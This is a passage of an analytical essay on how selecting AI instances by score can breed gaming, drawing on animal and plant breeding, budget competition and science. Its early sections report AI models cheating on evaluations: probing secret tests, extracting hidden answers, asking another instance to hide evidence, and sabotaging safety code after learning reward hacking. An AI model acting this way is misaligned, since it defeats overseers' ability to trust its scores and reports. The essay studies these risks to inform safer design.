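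The rule that penalizes agents with many children wouldn't do much to contain a trick. If a gaming agent has ten children, its own chance of being chosen as a parent again falls. But each child inherits the trick and the high score and starts with no children of its own, so the lineage can keep growing. One agent's perfect score doesn't show that a lineage grew this way. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, under human oversight, and kept a traceable record of each modification. These precautions make a hack easier to find and trace, but they don't stop a high-scoring agent from having descendants before anyone finds the hack.

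Like Lenat, Zhang and colleagues kept part of the system out of the agents' reach. The agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents, though the researchers suggested allowing this in future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents now lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides evolution with a measure of whole clades, called lineages here, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. Judging an agent partly by its descendants could expose a change that helps once but leads to no further improvement, though it would do less against a trick that every descendant can repeat.

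### Today's models supply the tricks

Current AI models can already game tests, so an allocator that runs them could produce gaming without a rare mutation. In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

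METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
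| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which the tests are reliable. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

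No copies competed in this evaluation, so it provides no evidence of selection. The model probably learned to cheat in training, and then did so on tasks where it saw an opportunity. But the figures support the fourth premise. The same work scored more than 20 times as high when METR accepted the cheating, and honest improvements of that size are rare. If some instances of such a model cheated more than others because of their notes or instructions, an allocator that missed the cheating would copy those instances first.

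The habit may spread to other instances without copying. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of its misbehavior.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. It added that it might worry more if later models seemed better behaved, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The Avida organisms show that selection could also produce cheats that avoid detection. If an allocator deletes every instance it catches cheating, the cheats that remain will be the ones it can't catch, and they will multiply if their scores are higher.

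Gaming a measure can also come with wider misbehavior. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the training, for example by sabotaging safety research code and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

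The researchers in this study trained one model rather than selecting among competing copies, so its behavior came from learning. But an allocator that copied the model for its high test scores would also have copied the sabotage, because the same weights produced both.

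## What animal and plant breeding shows

Farmers were choosing which animals and plants reproduce thousands of years before anyone bred computer programs. In the last century, breeders also kept careful records, which show what happened to the traits they selected for and to some they ignored.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a short formula:

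*response = heritability × selection differential*

The selection differential is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. Heritability is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit on average. Suppose quail average 100 grams, the ones a breeder picks as parents average 110 grams, and the heritability of weight is 0.3. The next generation should average 103 grams, because most of the parents' extra weight came from things like feed and luck, which they don't pass on.

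This is a special case of the Price equation, with imperfect inheritance. When an allocator copies running instances, only luck in the scores lowers the heritability. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, the heritability is 0.5, which is high for livestock.

Selecting on one trait also changes other traits that share its genes. Breeders call this a correlated response:

*correlated response = i × h × r × σ*

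Here *i* is the selection intensity, *h* is the square root of the selected trait's heritability, and σ is the genetic standard deviation of the other trait. The genetic correlation, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the genetic values of the two traits vary together.

Suppose breeders select cows for the protein in their milk and ignore fertility. A common measure of fertility is the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of nonpregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between this rate and protein yield. A reasonable value for σ is 2.7 percentage points, twice the spread in what young Holstein bulls pass on to their daughters according to USDA (2025), the US Department of Agriculture. If the heritability of protein yield is 0.3 and breeders keep the top tenth,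 the pregnancy rate changes by

*1.75 × 0.55 × (−0.18) × 2.7 = −0.47 points*

in one generation. By the conversion in *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle*, where one point is worth four days, cows would take nearly two days longer to conceive. A farmer would hardly notice that, but after ten generations at the same rate the delay would be about 19 days.

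The pregnancy rate has a heritability of only about 0.04, which means that cows differ in fertility mainly because of their health, their management and chance. Selection on protein can still lower fertility, but the low heritability hides the decline because the differences a farmer sees between individual cows have very little to do with their genes.

An allocator selects instances by their score and doesn't select directly for usefulness. If usefulness is hard to judge in any single instance, a decline in it would be as hard to spot as the loss of fertility in a breeding program.

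### Milk and fertility

American breeders did almost exactly this with Holstein cows. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Both trends were nearly linear.

Feed, housing and farm routines also changed in those 40 years, so we can't tell from the national figures whether selection was responsible. But since 1964 the University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins without selection and another that it selected for milk, both under the same management. Milk yield and fertility didn't change in the unselected cows, but followed the national trend in the selected ones. This comparison is much stronger evidence than most stories about side effects of selection.

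The milk records stayed accurate, but they left out what a farmer pays for repeated inseminations and for cows that never conceive. A gene that adds $100 of milk and costs $20 in lost fertility therefore counts as gaming, even though a cow that carries it is worth $80 more and most breeders would want her.

The US government's first economic index for dairy cattle, in 1971, gave 52% of its weight to milk and 48% to fat. No measure of fertility was added until 2003, according to *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004). VanRaden explains that health and fertility received little attention because breeders lacked accurate genetic evaluations for traits with low heritability. Many breeders also believed that better management would make up for any genetic decline, a belief that *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* calls untrue in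 hindsight.

Fertility entered the index with a weight of 7%. Cows' genetic merit for pregnancy rate had fallen by 1.0 point between 1990 and 2000, and VanRaden expected the new index to raise it by 1.0 point in the next decade. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the genetic trend in fertility went from near zero to large and favorable after 2008, when breeders began choosing bulls by their DNA. Actual pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000, so *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes part of the improvement to better management.

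Breeders can choose mostly the right parents using a score that leaves out something important. The American index took 32 years to include fertility, yet VanRaden estimated that the 2003 revision would add only 2% to genetic progress, worth about $5 million a year on top of $250 million. The rankings of bulls under the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.98. The old version was the index of 2000, which already included longevity and so captured some of the cost of infertility. A comparison with the milk-and-fat index of 1971 would probably show a larger difference.

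### The selection index

The breeder's standard remedy is to score animals on several traits at once. Lin (1978) traces the method to Smith, who developed an index for choosing plant lines in 1936, and to Hazel, who extended it to individual animals in 1943. An index adds up an animal's records, each multiplied by a weight:

*I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*

The breeder's real goal is the animal's total genetic worth, which adds up its genetic value for each trait, *g*, multiplied by what a unit of that trait is worth, *a*:

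*H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …*

The best weights maximize the correlation between *I* and *H*. Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) calls this correlation the accuracy of selection, since it measures how well the index tracks true worth. These weights are *b = P⁻¹Ga*, where *P* contains the variances and covariances of the records and *G* contains those of the genetic values.

A trait can decline even when the economic values are right. Suppose milk has a heritability of 0.3 and fertility has one of 0.04, their genetic correlation is −0.18, and their records are uncorrelated. Suppose also that a farmer values one standard deviation of either trait equally. The table gives the change in each trait in one generation, in standard deviations, at a selection intensity of 1.

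| Breeders select on | Milk | Fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk records alone | +0.30 | −0.020 |
| The best index of each cow's own records | +0.30 | −0.017 |
| The best index if genetic values were known exactly | +0.51 | +0.037 |

When breeders have only each cow's own records, the best index gives milk about 14 times the weight of fertility, because a fertility record reveals so little about a cow's genes. Fertility keeps falling, though it is worth as much to the farmer as milk, and rises only when breeders can measure it well. In practice they pool records from many relatives to measure it better, and VanRaden points out that a cow also has several fertility records in her life. An allocator with a few noisy audits is in a similar position to a breeder with only each cow's own records. However highly it valued honest repairs, it could still breed them out unless it ran enough audits to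 tell which lineages make them.

The current American index shows that a trait can decline even when the index gives it a positive weight. The 2025 version gives the daughter pregnancy rate a weight of 2.1%, down from 4.1%, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *National dairy genetic index update*. USDA expects selection on the index to lower the pregnancy rate by about 0.2 points over a decade, while two other measures of fertility, the conception rates of cows and heifers, rise by more than two points each. Giving up a little fertility may be the right choice if it is now worth less relative to milk fat, and unlike in the 1970s, breeders can see what they are giving up.

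An index requires a lot of information. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of every trait, along with the correlation between each pair of traits in both the records and the genes. For the American index, which combines 17 traits and groups of traits, that would be 323 numbers. Lin adds that estimates of these numbers contain sampling errors and that selection changes the numbers, so breeders have to keep measuring.

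Kempthorne and Nordskog explain in *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959) that Smith's original method was for plant varieties that perpetuate themselves, and that it involved essentially no genetic theory. Hazel needed genetic theory because a calf inherits only half of what each parent carries. An allocator that copies whole AI instances is closer to Smith's case and would need less of this theory, but it still has to separate lasting differences from luck.

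The economic values are harder to set. VanRaden quotes a geneticist who called choosing the goal perhaps the most difficult task in animal breeding, and he argues that selecting in the right direction matters more than selecting accurately or fast. For example, judges at cattle shows favored large cows, and many breeders learned as children that bigger was better. But large cows eat more, and there is no reason for an index that already counts milk to reward size as well. The 2025 index puts 11% of its weight against body size. Breeders who followed the show judges therefore spent years selecting for a trait that lowered their profits, even though the cows had no intent to mislead them.

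### Hens that harm their cage-mates

An index of an animal's own traits leaves out the animal's effects on its neighbors. Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that drives others from the feeder may lay more eggs because of it. A breeder who picks the best individual layers from such cages could therefore be picking hens that bully others.

The geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out the theory in the 1960s. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out his model. A hen's output is the sum of her own direct effect and the social effects of all her cage-mates, plus the part of each that she and they don't inherit. In a cage of *n* hens, her genes affect her own output once and that of *n* − 1 others, so her total breeding value is

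*direct effect + (n − 1) × social effect*

Suppose a hen in a cage of 12 has genes that add 20 eggs a year to her own output and cut the output of each of the other 11 hens by three. Her total breeding value is 20 − 33, or −13 eggs. A breeder selecting on individual records would choose her as a parent, and egg production would fall.

If the hens in a cage are unrelated, the response to individual selection has the same sign as

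*variance of direct effects + (n − 1) × covariance of direct and social effects*

With 12 hens and a direct variance of 100, selection backfires once the covariance is below about −9. If the social effects have a standard deviation of two eggs per cage-mate, this threshold is a correlation of only about −0.45 between a hen's own laying and her effect on each cage-mate's laying. Larger groups increase the harm because each animal affects more neighbors, though Ellen and colleagues expect its effect on each one to be weaker.

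Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested the alternative of selecting whole cages. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The hens had intact beaks, whereas commercial farms usually trim beaks to limit pecking injuries.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
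| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages had a death rate no higher than the 9.1% of unselected hens kept alone. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. They survived about twice as long during the test year and laid about 30% more eggs per day alive.

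Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so the fall in deaths could partly reflect changes in conditions from year to year. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison that addresses this problem, in which three types of hen from the same original stock were kept side by side in 12-bird cages. One was the group-selected line, one was unselected, and one was a commercial line that breeders had kept selecting for 20 years by the output of individual hens. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial hens. The order for egg production was different in single-bird cages, where the commercial hens laid the most.

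The commercial breeders had tested their hens in single-bird cages, where a hen had nobody to peck, so aggression can't have raised those hens' scores. It more likely rose as a correlated response, or because the test could never penalize it. People often say instead that the best layers got ahead by attacking their neighbors. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the lesson to the evaluation of scientists, says that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest. The hen comparison involves just one commercial line, and 89% is not a normal death rate on farms, which trim beaks and dim the lights.

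Experiments on quail come closer to the popular story, because the birds lived in groups and competed for food. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarizes one in which researchers fed the birds once a day, with limited access to the feeder, and selected for weight at six weeks. Selecting only for a bird's direct effect on its own weight produced no gain after 23 rounds, and deaths rose. Selecting on an index that also counted each bird's effect on its neighbors produced a gain of about half a gram per round. The standard error is half that figure, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

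In a second quail experiment, Muir and colleagues changed only which birds shared a cage. Selecting for weight raised it about ten times as much when cage-mates were relatives as when they were a random mix, and the gain in the random groups was not distinguishable from zero. A bird that bullies its relatives holds back birds that carry the same genes, so bullying loses some of its advantage.

For AI instances, this suggests two precautions. The first is to avoid testing each instance alone, because an allocator that does so could, like the commercial hen breeders, choose instances that work badly together. For example, an instance that ties up the shared test server would look excellent when tested alone. The second is to run copies of the same instance together. Ellen and colleagues show that when all the members of a group are clones, selecting the best individuals always moves the average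 in the intended direction, because whatever a member does to its neighbors also happens to its own lineage. Copying an instance is also much easier than cloning a hen. Keeping lineages apart would not prevent gaming that harms users instead of other instances.

Muir and colleagues report that selecting on an index of direct and social effects, meaning an individual's effects on itself and on its neighbors, worked much better than ignoring the social effects, but gained less than the theory predicted. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the estimated variances and covariances. Selecting whole families doesn't require those estimates, but it increases inbreeding, which in a fleet of instances would mean relying on fewer and fewer lineages.

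### Weeds that look like rice

Cows and hens had no way to inflate their records, but some weeds have done something close to that. A farmer who weeds by hand pulls up whatever doesn't look like the crop, so a weed that resembles the crop is more likely to survive and set seed. Biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry, after the Soviet plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. Williams explains in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry* that Vavilov developed the idea from his observations of oats and rye.

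Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds in rice paddies. In 2019 a team from China and the United States compared the genomes of barnyard grass plants from the Yangtze River basin, some of which looked like rice. Ordinary barnyard grass spreads its shoots outward from the base, but the plants that mimic rice hold theirs close to upright, as rice does. Their seedlings are hard to tell from rice seedlings.

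The mimics had descended from the ordinary plants, possibly as recently as 1,000 years ago, and had gone through a period when very few plants left descendants. The parts of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect a plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls the angle of its shoots. In Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), Longjiang Fan, one of the researchers, called this "unintentional selection similar to domestication". The genomes show that selection favored an upright shape and roughly when, but they can't show who did the selecting. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* points to continuous hand weeding, and it is hard to think of another reason for a weed to grow like rice in a rice field.

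Weeds that pass for rice are the closest match in breeding to the silenced warnings. The farmer uses a plant's appearance as a proxy for whether it will produce rice, and some plants that produce none still pass. The weed doesn't need to understand the farmer, just as an Avida organism didn't need to understand its test environment.

Weeding harder can make mimicry spread faster. Suppose one weed in 1,000 is a partial mimic. If farmers pull 50% of ordinary weeds and 40% of mimics each season, 50% of ordinary weeds and 60% of mimics survive, so the ratio of mimics to ordinary weeds grows by a factor of 1.2. Mimics become the majority after 38 seasons. If farmers instead pull 95% of ordinary weeds and 80% of mimics, the factor is 4 and mimics become the majority after five seasons. Harder weeding is still worthwhile because the field has far fewer weeds at first. The same trade-off would apply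 to an allocator that deletes more of the cheats it catches.

The mimics don't produce rice, which eventually becomes clear at harvest. A farmer who saved seed only from plants that had borne rice grain would stop replanting them. But barnyard grass drops its own seed, so it can return the next year without being replanted. Instances would depend on the allocator for every copy, so the allocator would have a better chance of getting rid of mimics than the rice farmer had, provided it waits to see what the instances' work produced before deciding which to copy.

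### How AI instances differ from livestock

Dairy breeding shows that selecting on a measure can improve what it measures. *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (Cole) reports that the protein American Holsteins produce rose steadily over 55 years, and that genetics accounts for about 60% of the gain. The gain is in real milk, which dairies weigh, test and pay for. We could expect similar success from an allocator whose instances produce something as easy to check as milk, and the main concern would be what its score left out.

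Cows also can't respond to the index, so none changed her behavior when breeders halved the weight on pregnancy rate in 2025. An instance that learned of a similar change could adjust the same day, either by doing better work or by finding the easiest way to satisfy the new rule. The correlations a breeder relies on also stay roughly stable for a few years, since only selection and changing conditions shift them. If instances can plan, publishing the index could change the correlations it depends on. This difference puts the allocator at a disadvantage and is the main reason for caution about using a selection index for AI.

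Slow generations gave breeders some protection, but the 40-year decline in fertility took only about six generations of bulls, which were about seven years old on average when the sons and daughters that replaced them were born. An allocator that copies its instances every week would go through six generations in six weeks. Breeders have since lost some of this protection. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that DNA testing cut the generation interval for bulls to less than two and a half years, but by then the index included fertility.

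Speed makes controlled experiments much easier for the allocator. Researchers in Minnesota had to feed and milk an unselected herd for decades to learn what selection had done. An allocator could store its original instances, run a few of them beside the current ones at any time, and give both the same faults to repair. It would have to compare their usefulness through audits, because the original instances would look worse on the score alone.

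Breeders, or at least the people they served, could also see the harm. A dead hen lays no eggs, and a cow that doesn't conceive costs her owner money whether or not the index counts fertility. But a silenced warning may cause no visible trouble until long after the allocator has copied the instance responsible, and the user who suffers may blame something else. How much this matters depends on the work. If bad repairs soon caused crashes that users traced to the right instance, the allocator could notice the harm about as easily as a dairy farmer can.

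Finally, dairy breeders in different countries used different selection indexes. Sweden's included 12 traits by 1975, when the American one counted only milk and fat. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the Nordic countries began selecting for fertility in 1994, nine years before the United States. Breeders could compare results across countries and buy semen from the better bulls. A singleton would have no outside population to compare with its own instances, unless it deliberately selected parts of its fleet using different scores.

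## What competition for budgets shows

Unlike cows, officials and managers usually know how their funders decide, so they can work out in advance what will bring in more money. Public agencies, company divisions and hospitals therefore show what happens when competitors understand the allocator. However, much of their gaming probably comes from planning and learning rather than selection.

### A bureau that alone knows its costs

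In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen proposed the best-known model of how public agencies compete for money. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget possible. He argued that salary, power, reputation and the ease of making changes all grow with the budget, so even an official who cares mainly about the public interest would want a bigger one. He also pointed out that a bureau offers the legislature a total output for a total budget, rather than selling its output at a price per unit. In his model, the legislature can only accept or reject the offer.

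Suppose a bureau inspects bridges and starts with the most dangerous ones, so each further inspection is worth a little less. *Q* inspections are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to the legislature and cost 60*Q*. After *Q* inspections, the next one is worth about 100 − 2*Q*, which falls to 60, the cost of one inspection, when *Q* is 20. Those 20 inspections are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves the largest possible surplus, 400.

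A legislature that knew the costs would buy 20 inspections. If only the bureau knows them, it can get the legislature to buy 40, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* disputes the model but explains how the bureau does this. The bureau finds the largest output it can produce for just under what the legislature thinks that output is worth, then exaggerates the cost of producing any less. Here it could claim that 20 inspections would cost 1,600, so that buying 20 looks no better than buying 40. The extra 20 inspections cost 1,200 but are worth only 800, which uses up the surplus of 400 from the first 20.

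The bureau does every inspection properly and at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find no waste. But if an inspection cost 40 instead of 60, there would be waste as well. The legislature's valuation peaks at 50 inspections, which are worth 2,500 and would cost only 2,000. The bureau would ask for the full 2,500 and find some way to spend the other 500. Niskanen calls this extra money "fat", and he expected a bureau in this position to care little about its costs.

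An allocator would have a similar problem if it knew what a lineage's work was worth but relied on the lineage to say how much compute the work needed. It could log the compute the lineage used, but it couldn't tell from the log how little would have been enough. Niskanen makes the same point about bureaus that spend more than their output requires. An analyst can't infer the lowest possible cost of such a bureau's output from its budget and output.

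Niskanen developed the model in a 1971 book, where he concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Critics disputed his assumptions about what motivates officials and how much power bureaus have.

In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected that a manager who spends the whole budget on output has nothing left for things like extra staff or travel. A manager might care more about the discretionary budget, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of the output. In the example, a manager who cared only about that would choose the efficient 20 inspections, charge 1,600 for them and keep the 400 surplus. According to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), Niskanen drew on this criticism when he revised his model in 1975. The revision changes how much the bureau produces, but the legislature still gets no surplus.

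The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials gain little from much of their budget, such as money they pass on to other agencies. He thought they would rather run a small, prestigious office close to ministers and move routine work elsewhere. If he was right, officials still shape their agencies to suit themselves, but the agencies don't necessarily grow.

Other critics doubted that legislatures are so helpless. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe modeled bargaining between a legislature and a bureau. They found that a budget-maximizing bureau doesn't necessarily produce too much, and that competition and privatization, which Niskanen had recommended, don't necessarily help. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress can control agencies with little effort by waiting for complaints, much as a fire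 department waits for alarms. An allocator could do this too, but an instance that suppresses warnings would also keep complaints from reaching it.

The evidence only partly supports the model. A 1991 collection of studies edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion found that bureaus do tend to ask for larger budgets, but the evidence that officials gain personally from the growth, or get most of what they ask for, was much weaker. The prediction of twice the efficient output is therefore best read as a limiting case, in which the bureau has all the information and all the bargaining power.

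### Effort spent on the decision-maker

Niskanen expected bureaus to put a lot of work into promotion, because a bureau can get a bigger budget by persuading the legislature that its output is worth more. Economists call similar efforts within an organization *influence activities*. Paul Milgrom analyzed them in 1988, partly in work with John Roberts. If a manager can make decisions that matter to the staff, the staff will spend time trying to sway those decisions instead of doing their jobs. The organization loses this time even if the manager sees through every attempt and decides correctly.

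For example, suppose two lineages compete for a spare block of compute. One would produce 10 more units of work with it than the other, but the allocator doesn't know which. If it invites both to make their case, each spends effort worth three units on doing so. Even if the allocator then chooses correctly, it gains 10 units and loses six, for a net gain of four. If it had tossed a coin, neither lineage would have had a reason to argue, and the allocator would have gained five units on average.

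An organization can therefore benefit from limiting its own discretion. Milgrom and Roberts recommended this for decisions that matter a lot to the staff but little to the organization. Airlines, for instance, often let flight attendants choose their routes in order of seniority, which leaves them nothing to lobby for. But if the better lineage would have produced 100 more units instead of 10, the allocator should have heard the arguments. The rule also works only if the manager won't bend it, since staff will lobby for exceptions they think they might get.

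Influence can also affect who gets the money. In 2000 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed a reason why company headquarters might give weak divisions too much to invest. The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting it, so has more reason to spend time on office politics or on improving their own job prospects elsewhere. Headquarters then has to offer that manager more to stay and work. The chief executive, who is spending other people's money, prefers to pay with a larger investment budget instead of cash.

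Only part of this would carry over to an allocator. An instance can't threaten to resign, and a singleton has no shareholders whose money it could give away. But instances that are bad at the work would still lose the least by lobbying, which would help produce the negative covariance between usefulness and inflation that appeared in the Price equation. The evidence from companies is also disputed. Several studies found that diversified firms overfunded their weak divisions, but Toni Whited argued in 2001 that errors in measuring the divisions' investment opportunities could explain such findings.

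### Targets in Soviet factories and English hospitals

Soviet planners tended to base each factory's next target on its last results, so a director who greatly exceeded one year's target would get a much harder one the next. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this the ratchet effect and quote the economist Alec Nove: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

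Suppose a factory could make 125 tractors a year. Its first target is 100, and each later target equals the previous year's output. A director who beats each target by 5% makes 105 tractors in the first year, then about 110, 116 and 122, and reaches 125 only in the fifth year. The country loses about 47 tractors over that time, while the planners see a factory that has exceeded its target every year.

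Selection on the current score would work against instances that game the measure by holding back work. An instance that closed 42 tickets when it could have closed 50 would get less compute than one that closed 50. Holding back would help it only if the allocator scored it against its own past results. Selection could then favor instances that improve slowly and steadily, even if they have no information about the scoring.

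A uniform target for every factory removes the ratchet but creates what Bevan and Hood call the threshold effect. It encourages factories below the target to improve and those above it to let their performance slip. Basing each factory's target on its past performance avoids this but brings back the ratchet. Soviet factories also neglected whatever the targets left out, especially quality.

The British government applied a milder form of the same system to health care in England. From 2001 it published an annual star rating for each health care organization, combining about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. Managers of organizations that did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

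The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, wrote that waiting times "duly fell, sharply and steadily". LSE is Bevan's university, so it had an interest in presenting his research as influential, but England can also be compared with other parts of the United Kingdom. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* describes the country's four health services as very similar apart from their models of governance. Scotland and Wales did not publish ratings to shame poor performers or tie rewards and sanctions directly to performance. If waiting times fell further in England, the targets are a likely reason, although governments can differ in other ways too.

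Some providers also gamed the targets. General practitioners had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter told the prime minister that many practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit and few just outside it. Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time targets for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that an estimated 25 patients had lost some of their vision as a result.

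The same target could have caused both the falling waits and the lost vision, because moving doctors from follow-up patients to new ones lets a hospital see new patients sooner but delays follow-ups. Whether this makes the hospital more useful depends on how much harm those delays do, which the waiting-time figures don't measure. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* notes that good measures existed for only a few things, such as waiting times, and that there was no usable data on the clinical quality of much of health care.

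Better measurement might not be enough. Bevan and Hood cite a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Milgrom in which the incentives leave out important parts of the job. In that model, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones would prevent serious gaming.

Bevan and Hood also divide health care providers by motive. "Honest triers" share the government's goals and don't manipulate their figures, while "reactive gamers" share those goals but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. Honest triers can turn into reactive gamers as they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A mostly honest health service may therefore become less honest even if its managers stay the same.

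### Growth without copying

The general practices that stopped booking ahead did so because managers read the target and responded to it, or heard how others had responded. They didn't descend from one practice that had discovered the trick. An incentive like this changes what existing organizations do, whereas selection changes which organizations there are, or how large each one is. Sacking managers who miss their targets comes closer to selection, but a new manager doesn't inherit the habits of a successful one elsewhere.

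Organizations rarely copy themselves because, as Miller and Drexler explain, management skills and ways of organizing are hard to pass on without changing them a great deal. Human markets can seldom produce and test many slight variants of a successful company, as nature does with a successful organism. Most evidence about budgets therefore concerns what clever competitors learn to do, and we can infer little from it about what copying would do to instances that learn nothing.

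But an agency's share of the total budget can grow without any copying. Miller and Drexler describe a "growth motive" in government, under which an agency does work that elected leaders will pay to expand, but avoids achieving its goals too cheaply in case they cut its budget. They argue that agencies will act this way whether or not anyone in them feels this motive, because growing agencies will come to dominate almost by definition. Even selfless staff could act this way, because an official who wants to do good needs to keep a position of influence, and officials have less influence when their agencies shrink.

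Suppose 100 agencies start with equal budgets, and each year 90 of the budgets stay the same while the other ten grow by 5%. After 46 years, those ten agencies have more than half of the total budget. This process meets the three conditions for selection if each agency's habits outlast its staff, because the agency then resembles what it was the year before. An allocator could produce the same effect by giving successful instances more compute, without copying them.

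The argument, like the Price equation, is nearly true by definition and doesn't establish causes. The ten agencies may have grown because they padded their costs or because they provided something that more and more people wanted.

### Laboratories that multiply by publishing

Scientific laboratories reproduce, loosely speaking, when graduate students learn methods in one laboratory and later start their own, and when other researchers imitate laboratories that do well. Universities hire and promote scientists partly by how many papers they have published, so methods that produce more papers should spread. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this process, which is probably the closest human case to an allocator that copies instances by score.

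The model contains 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish a new finding only if the test comes out positive. In the main version, every laboratory detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time. Laboratories differ in effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. At each step, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's level of effort with an occasional small change.

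The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what a laboratory would produce in 100 steps at three levels of effort if it did only new studies.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

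In the simulations, a laboratory that made the least possible effort published almost nine times as many papers as a careful one. As expected, effort fell and false findings became more common. This happened without anyone changing their methods to get ahead, because careless laboratories had more descendants.

The careless laboratory also makes more true discoveries, because it does more studies and is just as likely to detect a true hypothesis in each. On these figures, the careful laboratory is still more useful if a false finding does more than about a twentieth as much harm as a true one does good. That seems likely, since other scientists may spend months following up a false result, but the model doesn't establish it.

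Replication, a remedy that works like an audit, did not prevent the decline in effort. Smaldino and McElreath penalized any laboratory whose result failed to replicate by 100 times the value of the original paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell nearly to the minimum, though more slowly.

The penalty failed because the model copies the best performer in a group. In a simpler version with only careful and careless laboratories, frequent replication could give careful laboratories the higher average payoff. But some careless laboratories avoided a failed replication by luck and earned the highest payoffs of all.

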